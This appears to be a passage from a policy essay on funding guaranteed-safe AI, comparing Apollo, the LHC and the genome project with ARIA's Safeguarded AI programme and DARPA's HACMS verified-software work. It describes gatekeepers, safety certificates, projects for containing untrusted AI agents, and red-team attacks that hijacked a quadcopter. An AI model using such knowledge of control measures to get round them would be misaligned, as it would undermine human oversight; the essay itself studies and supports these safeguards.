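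A programme that funds several approaches in parallel also needs a way to choose the best one. Vaccine trials do this by comparing infections among people who did and did not receive the vaccine. No comparable trial would show which of two world models leaves out less of what matters.

Apollo made less use of rival designs. NASA had studied a crewed lunar landing since 1959, so it could answer promptly when President Kennedy asked in April 1961 whether America could beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. It then tested the parts in stages, spending $1.3 billion on Gemini, a series of two-person flights in Earth orbit, and $907 million on robotic lunar probes. Apollo's goal of landing people on the Moon and bringing them back alive before 1970 was as clear as the Manhattan Project's.

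Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts spending up to that landing at about $290 billion of the $309 billion total. The Planetary Society argues that the early money was important, because space projects that lack it leave hard problems unsolved and end up late and more expensive. The Society campaigns for space exploration, so it has some interest in that conclusion. But one would also expect early spending from a programme that had to finish designing its rockets before it could fly them.

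### A collider that overran and one that Congress cancelled

CERN began the LHC with the advantages of a 1964 theory that predicted the Higgs boson and an existing 27-kilometre tunnel from an earlier accelerator. The machine met one standard of success when its beams collided in November 2009, and a more important one when physicists used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN also supported parallel approaches, with two large detectors, ATLAS and CMS, that could check each other's discoveries. The collaborations that ran the detectors had their own funding, so CERN did not have to pay for all the duplication.

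The magnets were the largest unexpected cost. Physics World's *Collider costs shake CERN* reported in 2001 that CERN had underestimated the cost of some of them in its 1996 budget and needed about 700 million francs more in total, including detectors and computing. CERN's management set up five task forces and accepted an outside review. It also moved 33.5 million francs from other work to the collider and promised to find a sizeable part of the extra cost within its ordinary budget (CERN 2001), which was possible because that budget was already about a billion francs a year.

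CERN concluded in CERN Courier that a big project must measure its contingency (the reserve for unexpected costs) in absolute terms, not as a percentage. The collider cost three times as much as its predecessor, so a percentage overrun that had once been a nuisance was now a crisis. CERN also said it would start counting staff costs together with materials. A guaranteed-safe AI programme should do both from the beginning. Its world model is probably the equivalent of the collider's magnets, the part with the least reliable cost estimate.

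The Superconducting Super Collider in Texas would have reached almost three times the LHC's energy. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after almost $2 billion of construction. *Сколько же стоит LHC?* ("How much does the LHC cost?"), from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Russia, reproduces a comparison by the CERN physicist Gian Francesco Giudice, which shows the collider's estimated cost rising from $4.4 billion at approval in 1987 to $11.8 billion at cancellation. In the same comparison, the Hubble Space Telescope cost three times its first estimate to build, and the International Space Station went from $17.4 billion to $96 billion, although the larger figure includes operation. Apollo and the genome project look like exceptions to this pattern. A funder with a $1 billion estimate for something nobody has built before should be prepared to spend $3 billion.

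Frequent outside oversight also hurt the Texas project, according to the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, whom Giudice (2011) quotes in *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider*. Panofsky wrote that managers, in the name of cost control, discouraged design changes that the machine needed, and that the key scientists had little say in decisions. Giudice himself points to the end of the Cold War and a Congress determined to cut the deficit. He adds that two days before the cancellation, the House of Representatives had voted to keep the space station by a single vote, and he thinks prior agreements with other countries helped to save it. These explanations are compatible, and it is hard to say which mattered most. But the Texas project had few other sources of money once Congress lost patience, whereas CERN could free money by cutting its other experiments.

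### The Human Genome Project

The genome project resembles work on guaranteed-safe AI more than the other programmes do, because it produced information and depended on a tool that was still far too slow. Biologists could already read DNA in the mid-1980s, but even the best-equipped laboratories managed only about 1,000 base pairs (the chemical letters of DNA) a day. At that rate, one laboratory would have needed more than 8,000 years to read the three billion letters of the human genome once.

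In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council proposed a 15-year human genome project at about $200 million a year. *The Human Genome Project*, by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, describes how they ran it for its three main funders, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US Department of Energy and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. They wrote it in April 2003, when they had good reason to be pleased with their work, so it is most reliable on numbers and dates.

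The project began by mapping the genome and improving the technology. Pilot projects at a dozen centres tried to speed up different steps. NIH then gave more money to the centres that did well and phased out those that failed to become productive and cheap enough. This was also a parallel bet, and the funders could judge it fairly because they could compare the centres on the cost of a finished base. The target was 25 cents, and by November 2002 the centres had reached 9 cents.

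The United States spent about $1.8 billion on the Human Genome Project from 1990 to 1998, according to the Department of Energy, yet by February 1999 the centres had sequenced less than 15 per cent of the genome. That fraction understated the project's progress, because the automation, software and new machines were nearly ready. Between April 1999 and June 2000 the centres produced a draft of about 90 per cent of the genome, for an estimated $300 million worldwide according to NHGRI, and then spent about $150 million on finishing it.

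NHGRI estimates that a second genome of the same kind would have cost about $50 million in 2003. By 2006 a good draft cost about $14 million, and by late 2015 it cost less than $1,500. The project had paid for some of the research that made sequencing cheaper, including work on the capillary machines that the centres used in the final years, so governments might not have got the same savings by waiting. Later methods, which owed less to the project, brought most of the remaining fall in price. The case for waiting may be stronger for formal proof, since AI companies are already improving provers for their own reasons. A public programme that paid people to formalise everything by hand today could do so shortly before the price fell sharply, as happened with the first draft genome, which cost $300 million.

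In May 1998 the public project gained a private rival, Celera Genomics, which planned to sequence the genome on its own. The public project's leaders feared that scientists would have to pay a subscription to see Celera's results. In February 1999 Collins proposed bringing the public draft forward by 18 months. The centres had found that attempts to increase output more than two- or threefold in a year nearly always failed, and they now had to increase it about tenfold in a few months. The new machines performed poorly at first, but by January 2000 the centres together were reading 1,000 base pairs a second.

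Collins and colleagues note that some scientists had called for a faster schedule since the mid-1990s, before Celera existed. That is a fair point, but managers of a public project would be unlikely to admit that a competitor had made them hurry. Celera probably deserves some of the credit for the faster schedule. The rivalry also had drawbacks, as several attempts to merge the two efforts failed and outside observers worried that the quarrel was damaging everyone involved.

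The deeper disagreement was about access. In 1991 the American funders had required centres to release data within six months. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the public consortium agreed that centres would put assembled stretches of sequence longer than one or two thousand bases into the public domain within 24 hours. This prevented centres from holding back their results and let researchers anywhere use them long before the genome was complete.

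A programme on guaranteed-safe AI could adopt the same rule for definitions, proofs and models. Quality control would be easier, because a small program can check a proof, whereas the genome centres had to recheck samples of one another's sequences. There would be exceptions, because a detailed model of how a pathogen spreads or a grid fails could help an attacker. The genome project had fewer such worries, although it set aside 3 to 5 per cent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions. The same share of $1 billion would be $30 million to $50 million, which could pay for a good deal of public deliberation about safety specifications.

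The Human Genome Project's leaders also set a sensible finishing point. Their formal goal was to sequence 95 per cent of the part of the genome that contains genes, to 99.99 per cent accuracy, and they finished two years early, in April 2003. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project* states that this "essentially complete" sequence covered 92 per cent of the genome and still had almost 400 gaps. Another consortium filled the last gaps in 2022, so a goal of sequencing every base would have made the project 17 years late.

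### Beside the capital spending of AI companies

The sums proposed for guaranteed-safe AI are small next to any of these programmes, and tiny next to what the largest technology companies spend on data centres and other equipment. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to spend 77 per cent more than in 2025. The $725 billion works out at about $2 billion a day. In July 2026 Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported that Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, had raised their plans, so the total is now higher.

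| Programme | Approximate cost in recent dollars | Time the four companies take to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's £59 million programme | $80m | 1 hour |
| A focused research organization | $100m | 1 hour and 10 minutes |
| A hypothetical larger programme | $1bn | 12 hours |
| Human Genome Project (US share) | $7bn | 3 to 4 days |
| Large Hadron Collider | $8bn | 4 days |
| Operation Warp Speed | $16bn | 8 days |
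| Manhattan Project | $32bn | 16 days |
| Apollo | $145bn to $309bn | 10 to 22 weeks |

A focused research organization (FRO) is a time-limited non-profit with a full-time team, set up to achieve one technical goal that neither universities nor companies would. The $100 million is a round figure for a large FRO. Even with the highest estimate for Apollo, the five historical programmes together cost about half of what the four companies plan to spend this year.

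The comparison has limits, because the companies expect to earn their money back by selling computing and services, whereas a programme on guaranteed-safe AI would give much of its work away. It does show that a single company could afford $1 billion, as could a government. A programme would have little bargaining power for processors, which it would have to rent in a market where these companies spend tens of billions of dollars, or for staff, some of whom it would have to hire away from them.

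The gap is just as wide when measured against the economy. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in their peak years, which today would be more than $120 billion a year. Nobody in this field has proposed spending close to that. A five-year, $1 billion programme would spend $200 million a year, less than half the average annual US spending on the genome project in today's money.

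The draft and finished genome sequences cost about $450 million between 1999 and 2003, or nearly $800 million in 2025 dollars. So $1 billion would pay for the production phase of something like the genome project, but not for the decade of mapping and tool-building that came first. The equivalent early work on automated proof may be largely finished, and companies have paid for much of it, but the early work on world models has hardly begun.

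### No agreed finished product

Giudice includes a well-defined target in his description of Big Science, and each of the five programmes had one. People building a bomb, a Moon rocket or a vaccine could recognise success even if they disagreed about almost everything else. Researchers in guaranteed-safe AI don't agree on a target. Dalrymple's 2022 plan was for a model of the world and a policy certified within it, while Tegmark and Omohundro wanted hardware that would not run unproven programs. Other people would be content with software that nobody can hack. All of them would regard a certified microgrid controller as a demonstration rather than the finished product.

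American energy research since the 1970s may therefore be a better guide than the Manhattan Project. Stine calculates that the US government spent $118 billion on it over 35 years, in 2008 dollars, more than her figure for Apollo. From 1975 to 1980 it spent about $7 billion a year, the same as Apollo's average. People have generally judged the results less successful. Stine attributes this to the programme's several goals, which could conflict. It was meant to develop a variety of energy sources, make them commercially viable and protect the environment. Private firms and households also had to want the technology, while NASA and the army had only to satisfy the government that paid them.

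The US government's Synthetic Fuels Corporation backed large projects that industry would not support on its own. It closed in 1986, after oil prices had fallen and the Reagan administration had declined to support it. Demand for guaranteed-safe AI could also fall short. Its main users would be AI companies and the owners of grids and factories, who could decide that testing was good enough, or that a certified system was too slow and refused too many useful actions. A government can create demand by requiring certificates, but the programme would then depend on a law as well as on research.

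Some parts of the work have a recognisable end. A programme could promise a proof checker that is itself verified, or a formal library that covers a named set of textbooks. More ambitiously, it could promise a controller that keeps a real grid's frequency and voltage within stated limits under every disturbance in a stated set, and then run it for a year. Independent engineers could judge whether a team had delivered any of these, so a funder could pay several teams and drop the slower ones. Engineers could not judge a world model meant to certify a general AI in the same way, because they might discover a critical omission from the model only after somebody had relied on the proof.

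## A government research agency: ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple started Safeguarded AI at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), originally to build something close to a certified controller for a real electricity grid. ARIA has since funded about 40 projects through the programme. It has also cancelled the programme's largest planned award, changed its main application and replaced its director. The programme now has enough history to judge how well a government agency runs this kind of research.

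### How ARIA runs a programme

Parliament created ARIA through a 2022 Act to fund ambitious research with a high risk of failure. A single programme director holds much of the power over each programme. The director first publishes a thesis, a paper that sets out a technical goal and explains why it might be achievable, and asks for criticism. According to Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, the goal should change what people think is possible, have the potential to bring very large social and economic returns, and be unlikely to be achieved without ARIA.

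The director then issues calls for proposals, each covering one part of the work. Universities, companies, non-profits and independent researchers can all apply. A team's work can change during the three years after it wins a call. Dalrymple planned to start each theory researcher on one or two problems, and thought it might make sense to move people to different problems every quarter or even every month.

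Ammann's team also reserve the right to make no awards in a given round of the current call, to pause the call or to close it early. The team is small. In October 2026 the programme page listed five people, including Dalrymple, who is now an adviser.

### The thesis of 2024

Dalrymple published the first version of his thesis in February 2024. He wanted to demonstrate a gatekeeper by the end of the programme in at least one narrow domain, where an AI system would perform better and fail less often than what people already used. Full deployment in that domain had to be worth billions of pounds. Electricity was an obvious candidate. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gives the cost of balancing Britain's grid in 2022/23 as £7 billion, so a saving of 1 per cent would be worth £70 million a year, more than the programme's whole budget.

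He divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer a common objection to guaranteed-safe AI.

The first area, scaffolding, would build a language and tools that grid engineers or epidemiologists could use to write models and specifications, and a checker for proofs about them. This is a response to some people's objection that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world.

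Others accept that a specification is possible but think an AI trained to satisfy it could not compete economically. The machine-learning area would train a controller for a complex system, at least in simulation. The controller would have proven limits on its chance of failure and still outperform uncertified rivals.

The last objection is that nobody would use such a system even if it worked. The applications area would try to get an organisation to run one in practice.

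The thesis also shows what a safety specification for a physical system might look like. Dalrymple's example limits the probability that the AI injures somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing:

$$P(\text{injured with the AI acting, and unharmed had it done nothing}) \le p$$

The second condition matters for a grid controller, which should not have to answer for a blackout that was going to happen anyway. A typical certificate would then establish a statement about the system's state $x$ at two times:

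$$A(x(t_0)) \Rightarrow P\big(B(x(t_1))\big) \in [l, u]$$

If condition $A$ holds at the start, the probability of outcome $B$ at a given later time lies between $l$ and $u$. Dalrymple also wanted a backup controller that performed less well but had stronger guarantees across more situations. It would take over whenever the system failed to verify the main controller's next action.

After public feedback, he revised the thesis to bring the first applications work forward, so that people who understood real grids and factories could influence the tools early. He also accepted a weaker kind of guarantee. The revised machine-learning goals covered levels 7 to 9 on the scale of verifiers, and level 7 falls just short of a strong guarantee. The programme could therefore have met one of its goals without producing a quantitative guarantee.

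### Where the money went

ARIA committed £59 million over four years, an average of £14.75 million a year. The programme runs only from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, which raises the average to about £17 million. In dollars, this is roughly a tenth of what a five-year, $1 billion programme would spend each year.

| Call | Announced money | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | £3.5m | At least 18 projects |
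| Software platform and interfaces | – | Teams at work |
| Social and political questions | – | Six teams |
| Machine learning | £18m | Cancelled in November 2025 |
| First applications | – | Nine teams, with no follow-on call |
| Cybersecurity | £20m | Eight projects, with the call still open |

A dash marks a missing figure. The three announced sums total £41.5 million, leaving £17.5 million of the original budget for everything else.

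The theory call was cheap. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18 theory projects, so if £3.5 million covered them all, they averaged less than £200,000 each. The researchers' joint task is to write a dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems will express world models, specifications and certificates. One hard problem is combining three kinds of uncertainty. A modeller may know the odds of an event, may know only that it could happen, or may not know whether a process will ever finish. Dalrymple noticed that mathematicians studying computation and the developers of infra-Bayesianism had independently found much the same structure for combining them, and he wanted to unify the two.

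By September 2026, ARIA listed at least seven of the projects as closed, including one led by the infra-Bayesian theorist Vanessa Kosoy, while 11 were still active. A closed project may simply have reached the end of its contract.

In April 2025 ARIA was also funding six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy to study how safety specifications could reflect what a society wants. The same month, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced two of the nine applications projects. One would check AI systems that run business processes. The other, SAGEflex, concerned a future British grid with millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries, too many for a central controller to manage. Each device could learn to make its own decisions while co-operating with the others, but grid operators have not adopted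 this technique because it has no safety guarantees. The SAGEflex team therefore planned to write safety specifications and a graded series of test problems.

A third project went to HASH, a start-up that studied the supply of medicines. Its team did the slow groundwork that world models require, interviewing more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and building a library of mathematical models of what they do.

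### How a demonstration was supposed to change the world

Dalrymple hoped the £59 million would change what governments and AI companies believed was possible. He did not expect it to pay for a global safety system, and he used a simple game to explain why changing these beliefs might be enough.

Each player in the game develops advanced AI and can either promise to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the acute risk period is over, or continue without restrictions. How attractive the promise is depends on how many years of research the safe route needs and what fraction of unrestricted AI's profits it would earn in the meantime.

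Dalrymple thought people currently expected the safe route to take about 30 years and to earn 3 per cent of those profits. With those expectations, each player prefers to carry on whatever the others do. If the route looked somewhat shorter and more profitable, the players would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would gain from an agreement but each would gain more by breaking it. He hoped a successful programme would change the perceived numbers to 13 years and 6 per cent. The players would then be in a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to keep the agreement as long as it expects the others to, so a stable agreement is possible.

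He guessed that the true numbers after a successful programme would be even better: 10 years and 20 per cent. All of these figures are assumptions. A gatekeeper that balanced a grid well would be decent evidence that certified AI can make money. It would give a sceptical government much less evidence about how long it would take to model disease or human behaviour, which would presumably take up most of the 10 or 13 years.

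### The £18 million call

Dalrymple planned to give the machine-learning work to one British institution. It would adapt a frontier model to turn experts' descriptions into formal models, reason consistently with those models, prove that actions were safe, and train controllers that a verifier could check.

A method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also work for specifications written by criminals, so Dalrymple wanted the institution to keep its work secret by default, under strict security, with a diverse board deciding what to release. The institution would also have needed to hire first-rate machine-learning researchers, and his thesis lists as an open question whether strong enough participants could be found in Britain or persuaded to move there.

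ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit to do this. According to its archive of calls, ARIA paid up to five teams in the first phase to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It would have chosen the winner in the second phase.

It never did. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded his expectations. He now thought that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities the winner was supposed to develop.

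Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would more likely than not select nobody. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple says it had not occurred to him that he could. He quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call. ARIA later moved the £18 million to the work on tools.

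This is ARIA's own account, so it is likely to make the agency look decisive. Even so, few public funders would cancel their largest award because of two conversations. The cancellation spared the applicants from finishing a competition they would probably all have lost, and ARIA from feeling obliged to pick one of them.

The applicants still lost some work. The five teams spent at most three and a half months each, or 17.5 team-months in total. If each team had five people who each cost £100,000 a year, the work cost about £730,000, or 4 per cent of the planned award. ARIA paid for that phase, so the teams' main losses were probably the other projects they could have pursued and any plans they had made for a new institution.

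ARIA took much longer to start this work than to stop it. By November 2025, Dalrymple's first thesis was 21 months old, and nobody had begun the main machine-learning project. Starting earlier might have produced useful results before frontier models caught up, but ARIA might also have spent £18 million on methods that those models made obsolete, which is the usual argument for waiting.

Later evidence supports Dalrymple's forecast for software. According to *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* in The Indian Express, the company's researchers used AI to verify key parts of the Signal messaging app's protocol in a four-week project. The forecast is less certain for physical systems. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve at programming and mathematics, but much less reason to train a grid controller that a verifier can certify. The £18 million project was the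 main part of the programme meant to show that such a controller could compete with uncertified ones. Without it, ARIA has no comparable effort to answer the second objection.

### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA next dropped the follow-on call for applications in physical systems. The nine existing teams could finish their projects, and a few might get extensions. ARIA had originally planned for two to four of the application areas to grow into full projects using the programme's tools. Teams such as HASH had therefore prepared for a stage that ARIA cancelled, although HASH is still working with industrial partners.

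Ammann's team explain the change on the programme's page. The programme had hoped to give AI companies a safer way to sell access to powerful models, by offering customers certified solutions to particular problems instead of a chatbot that attempts almost anything. This would have reduced the risk only if companies kept their most dangerous general-purpose models off the open market, and ARIA concluded that events had disproved the hypothesis that they would.

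The same page announced that Ammann would replace Dalrymple as programme director and Dalrymple would stay on as technical adviser. She had helped run the programme since before its launch, so the change caused little disruption, and the theory and tooling contracts continued. By then ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led the American HACMS programme on verified software.

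In a second version of the thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers "has become less likely". Dalrymple's game was meant to bring about that agreement. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with its software. Ammann still wants gatekeeper-like guarantees for physical systems eventually, but the programme no longer has to demonstrate them first.

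Ammann's most ambitious comparison for the theory work is with databases. In 1970 Edgar Codd proposed the relational model, a mathematical way to organise data in tables, and an industry grew up around it. She hopes for an equally general way to store uncertain knowledge about how systems behave, with AI agents as its main users.

The infrastructure would then combine a database with a proof checker. In Ammann's design, an AI agent would have to submit a proof with each theorem it stored, and the database would reject the entry if the proof failed. Today a programmer usually saves a file first and runs the checker afterwards. The database would recheck only what a change affected, so thousands of agents could each work on their own copy and merge their results later. When two changes conflicted, the database would report which requirement they violated together, whereas today's version-control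 tools usually just show two clashing pieces of text.

Some entries would be neural certificates, which do the same job as the microgrid's Lyapunov function. People may be unable to write such a function by hand for a more complicated system, but an AI can train a neural network to act as one. The database would store each certificate with its world model. If the checker found a case where the certificate failed, the AI would use that case in its next attempt.

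A third strand of work is developing interfaces that show reviewers the hidden assumptions in a specification and the strange cases that technically satisfy it. The fourth deals with questions such as how a regulator could check a company's certificate without seeing its confidential designs.

### Eight weeks to build something and break it

Ammann's £20 million call for cybersecurity proposals opened on 20 May 2026. Ammann argues that attackers currently have the advantage because defenders have to close every gap, while an attacker needs to find only one. A program that provably stays within its permitted behaviour has no such gaps.

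The argument applies only to attacks made purely by sending data to a machine, which by the call's estimate account for 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cybercrime. It excludes tricking employees, exploiting badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers' software and measuring a chip's physical emissions. Even perfectly verified software would therefore leave most of the cost of cybercrime, although defenders could then concentrate on the remaining kinds of attack.

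Each "Blue Team" would receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build and verify software that people could use. One independent "Red Team", with £2 million to £3 million, would try to break everything the Blue Teams made. The work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building, one for attacks, and one for reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. This design addresses the weakness of proofs, because the Red Team can look for whatever the specification left out. A world model of a national grid couldn't be tested as quickly, because nobody would let a Red Team cause real blackouts.

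AI would have to make the teams many times more productive than earlier verification projects before they could protect much important software. According to the call, verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that rate, three people working for 15 months would verify about 1,300 lines.

There is some evidence that it can. The call cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications for which language models had to write programs with proofs. Ordinary models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, but on only 27 per cent in Lean. However, the benchmark provided finished specifications, while the Blue Teams have to work out their own.

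By October 2026 Ammann's team had eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims ranged from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In its call, ARIA had expected to fund at most six Blue Teams and one Red Team. If one of the eight is the Red Team and every award is at the bottom of its range, the projects cost £19.5 million in total, almost all the money available. Since the call remains open to more Blue Teams, ARIA has probably either made smaller awards or found extra funds.

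These projects use AI to write trustworthy software and may help to confine AI agents that people cannot trust, but they do not certify an advanced AI. Even critics such as Hatfield-Dodds favour work of this kind. ARIA has put most of its new money into the part of guaranteed-safe AI with the fewest opponents, and has postponed the part that the Open Agency plan most needed.

### Speed, talent and incentives

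ARIA can now act quickly. The timetable for its cybersecurity call allowed 15 weeks from the call's opening to the start of work, and proposals were limited to five pages. A crash programme should copy this. It should also avoid the delay to the machine-learning project, which had to wait while ARIA ran other calls and then a two-phase competition. That order made sense on a small budget, because the results of each stage could shape the next. A funder in more of a hurry would have started a small machine-learning team alongside the theorists in 2024 and accepted that some of its work would be wasted.

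ARIA has a good record of attracting talent for theoretical work. It found specialists at universities from York to Pisa and Tallinn, and it funded several people without university posts, which matters in a field with so few experts.

ARIA can also offer engineers more than its small public budget might suggest. The cybersecurity call expects a Blue Team of two to four people to spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle. Over eight cycles, computing could take £1.6 million of a £3 million award. The remaining £1.4 million would give a team of three about £370,000 per person per year, including overheads, which is far more than a university researcher usually costs. ARIA could therefore attract some people from companies, though not the most sought-after researchers at frontier labs.

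Nobody knows whether ARIA could have attracted a strong team for the machine-learning project. Dalrymple expected to reject all the applicants, but his stated reason was that a separate team had become less valuable, and he did not criticise them. A programme that wanted to train its own frontier-scale models would have to find out whether it could recruit such a team, and it would need far more than £18 million.

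ARIA has better incentives than a company to produce shared tools, because it does not have to sell them. All the tooling work is open-source or has a similarly permissive licence by default. Dalrymple expects frontier labs to train their models on the toolkit's problems, which would make the models better at using the tools.

The agency has less incentive to take on problems that will not produce results before the programme ends. Ammann needs convincing demonstrations by the end of 2027. Dalrymple preferred software partly because it gives faster feedback. He was right that it does, but an agency with a four-year programme will often find a good reason to choose the faster subject. Building world models of grids, hospitals and supply chains requires long relationships with the people who run those systems, and ARIA gave up those relationships when it dropped the follow-on call.

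The director's discretion can have a similar effect. It let Dalrymple abandon his own plan without having to defend it for years, which is admirable, but it also leaves a partner who spends a year preparing for the next stage with no assurance that the stage will happen. A larger programme could keep the freedom to cancel but promise a few essential partners, such as a grid operator, enough money to continue for several years whatever else changed.

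### Who maintains the tools after 2027

Ammann expects others to build the toolkit's most important applications after the programme ends. Researchers, start-ups and AI companies will do this only if the toolkit still works, and her thesis lists its future maintenance, documentation, standards and governance among the questions ARIA has yet to answer.

The problem is more serious for this software than for most research code, because a bug in the checker, like those in Lean's kernel, casts doubt on every certificate that depends on it. Somebody has to be available to fix such bugs within days.

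Paying ten engineers £150,000 each would cost £1.5 million a year, about a tenth of the programme's annual spending. ARIA could put aside £7.5 million to pay them for five years, or persuade the companies that use the toolkit to share the cost. A new organisation would need to hire its first maintainers well before the end of 2027, while the people who wrote the software were still under contract and could explain it to them.

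## A defence research agency: DARPA's verified-software programmes

Before she ran ARIA, Kathleen Fisher started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. The programme put formally verified software on a real helicopter. Research teams rebuilt the software of several vehicles to keep hackers out, and professional hackers then tried to break in.

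*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes what happened. All three helped to manage the programme, so they had reason to present it favourably, but the hackers' reports are better evidence than most managers can offer.

### Attacking a quadcopter and a helicopter

The aircraft team worked on an open-source quadcopter, which every researcher could study, and the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. Only Boeing's engineers had access to the helicopter. Researchers tried each technique on the quadcopter before Boeing applied it to the Little Bird.

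The hackers, known as the Red Team, could read all the source code and design documents but had to attack remotely. DARPA focused on remote attacks because an attacker could use one against many vehicles at once. It also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

The Red Team first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by the developers of one of the programme's main components, reports that the Red Team could also have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

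In the first 18-month phase, the researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software. The company Galois designed Ivory, a programming language that rules out common memory errors, and used it to rewrite the flight controls and communications. The team proved that the new system, about 80,000 lines of code, never misused memory, dropped every message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and eventually acted on every valid message it received. They could not guarantee that messages would arrive, because an enemy can jam the radio. Proving these properties was useful, but it fell far short of proving that all 80,000 lines do what they should.

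The Red Team had another six weeks with the rebuilt quadcopter and could not break in.

The second phase was more realistic, because the owner of an existing aircraft can rarely replace all its software. The researchers left an unverified camera program running on Linux and isolated it from the critical code with the verified kernel seL4. They gave the Red Team full control of the Linux partition. During a flight, the Red Team destroyed the camera program but could not escape from the partition or affect the flight. Boeing made similar changes to the helicopter and flew it 18 months earlier than planned. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

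In the third phase, the researchers added verified geofencing, a monitor that overrides the other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission near a Boeing site in Arizona without the safety pilot touching the controls, while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer.

The geofence is close to a simple gatekeeper. It is cheap because its specification is about one easily measured thing, the aircraft's position.

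However, the developers did not prove that the whole aircraft was secure. The networking code was ordinary C, and they relied on encryption to limit the damage if an attacker took it over. They used an informal argument to link the proofs about individual parts to the security of the whole system.

HACMS took four and a half years. Fisher and colleagues do not give its budget, so the best evidence on what verification costs comes from seL4.

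### The price of a line of proof

A team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, finished the first proof of seL4 in 2009. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, explain how they connected three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one, $A$, states what each operation should achieve. An executable specification, $E$, adds the data structures and algorithms. The last is the C program, $C$, that people actually run. The team proved that

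$$\text{behaviours}(C) \subseteq \text{behaviours}(E) \subseteq \text{behaviours}(A)$$

This relation is called refinement. If nothing $A$ allows can crash the kernel, the C program cannot crash it either. Researchers can prove many further properties about $A$, which is much simpler than the C program. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few other components were correct.

Most of the work went into proving invariants. To delete an object safely, for example, the kernel must check that nothing still refers to it, and the team had to prove that every other operation preserved the facts this check relies on. They proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80 per cent of the effort in the first of the two refinement steps.

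Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code. The proof then uncovered another 144, many of them simple typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give a breakdown of the effort.

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools, libraries and methods | 9 |
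| Specifications and proofs of the kernel itself | 11.5 |
| Total | 22.7 |

Later security proofs took another 4.1 person-years, bringing the total close to the 27 person-years given in ARIA's cybersecurity call. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof, including its libraries, had about 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of C.

The team put the total cost at $362 per line of C. They estimated that a second kernel of the same kind would take only 8 person-years, or $127 a line, because the tools and methods already existed. Both prices work out to about $139,000 per person-year, which would be cheap for such specialists today.

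In 2009 the team wrote that certifying software to a high standard by conventional means costs about $10,000 a line, or $87 million for seL4. In 2014 they called this an "embarrassing typo" and corrected it to $1,000 a line, which is the right figure for comparisons with the cost of their proof. Conventional certification would therefore have cost nearly three times as much as the proof, not nearly thirty times, and the proof also gave stronger assurance.

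At these rates, a million lines would cost the following.

| | At seL4's original rate | At the estimated rate for a second kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Person-years | 2,600 | 920 |
| Cost at the team's own prices | $362m | $127m |
| Cost at $300,000 per person-year | $780m | $280m |

A $1 billion programme could probably afford the work, but hiring would be harder. The work would need 184 specialists for five years even at the lower rate, and about 520 at the higher one. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 study that estimated there were fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts worldwide. There are probably more now, but a programme would still have to train many of its own staff.

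These totals could easily be several times too high or too low. Kernels are unusually hard to verify because their parts depend on one another. CompCert, a verified C compiler, took only three person-years for 42,000 lines of code and proof. A compiler works in separate stages, and its specification is short: the compiled program must behave like the source program. A million lines of well-separated code might therefore cost much less than the table suggests.

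The seL4 team designed the kernel and the proof together and rearranged the code when that made the proof easier. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing software, because somebody first has to work out what it was supposed to do. The seL4 proof also applied only to the kernel running on a single processor. Most large programs run several tasks at once, which gives them many more possible states.

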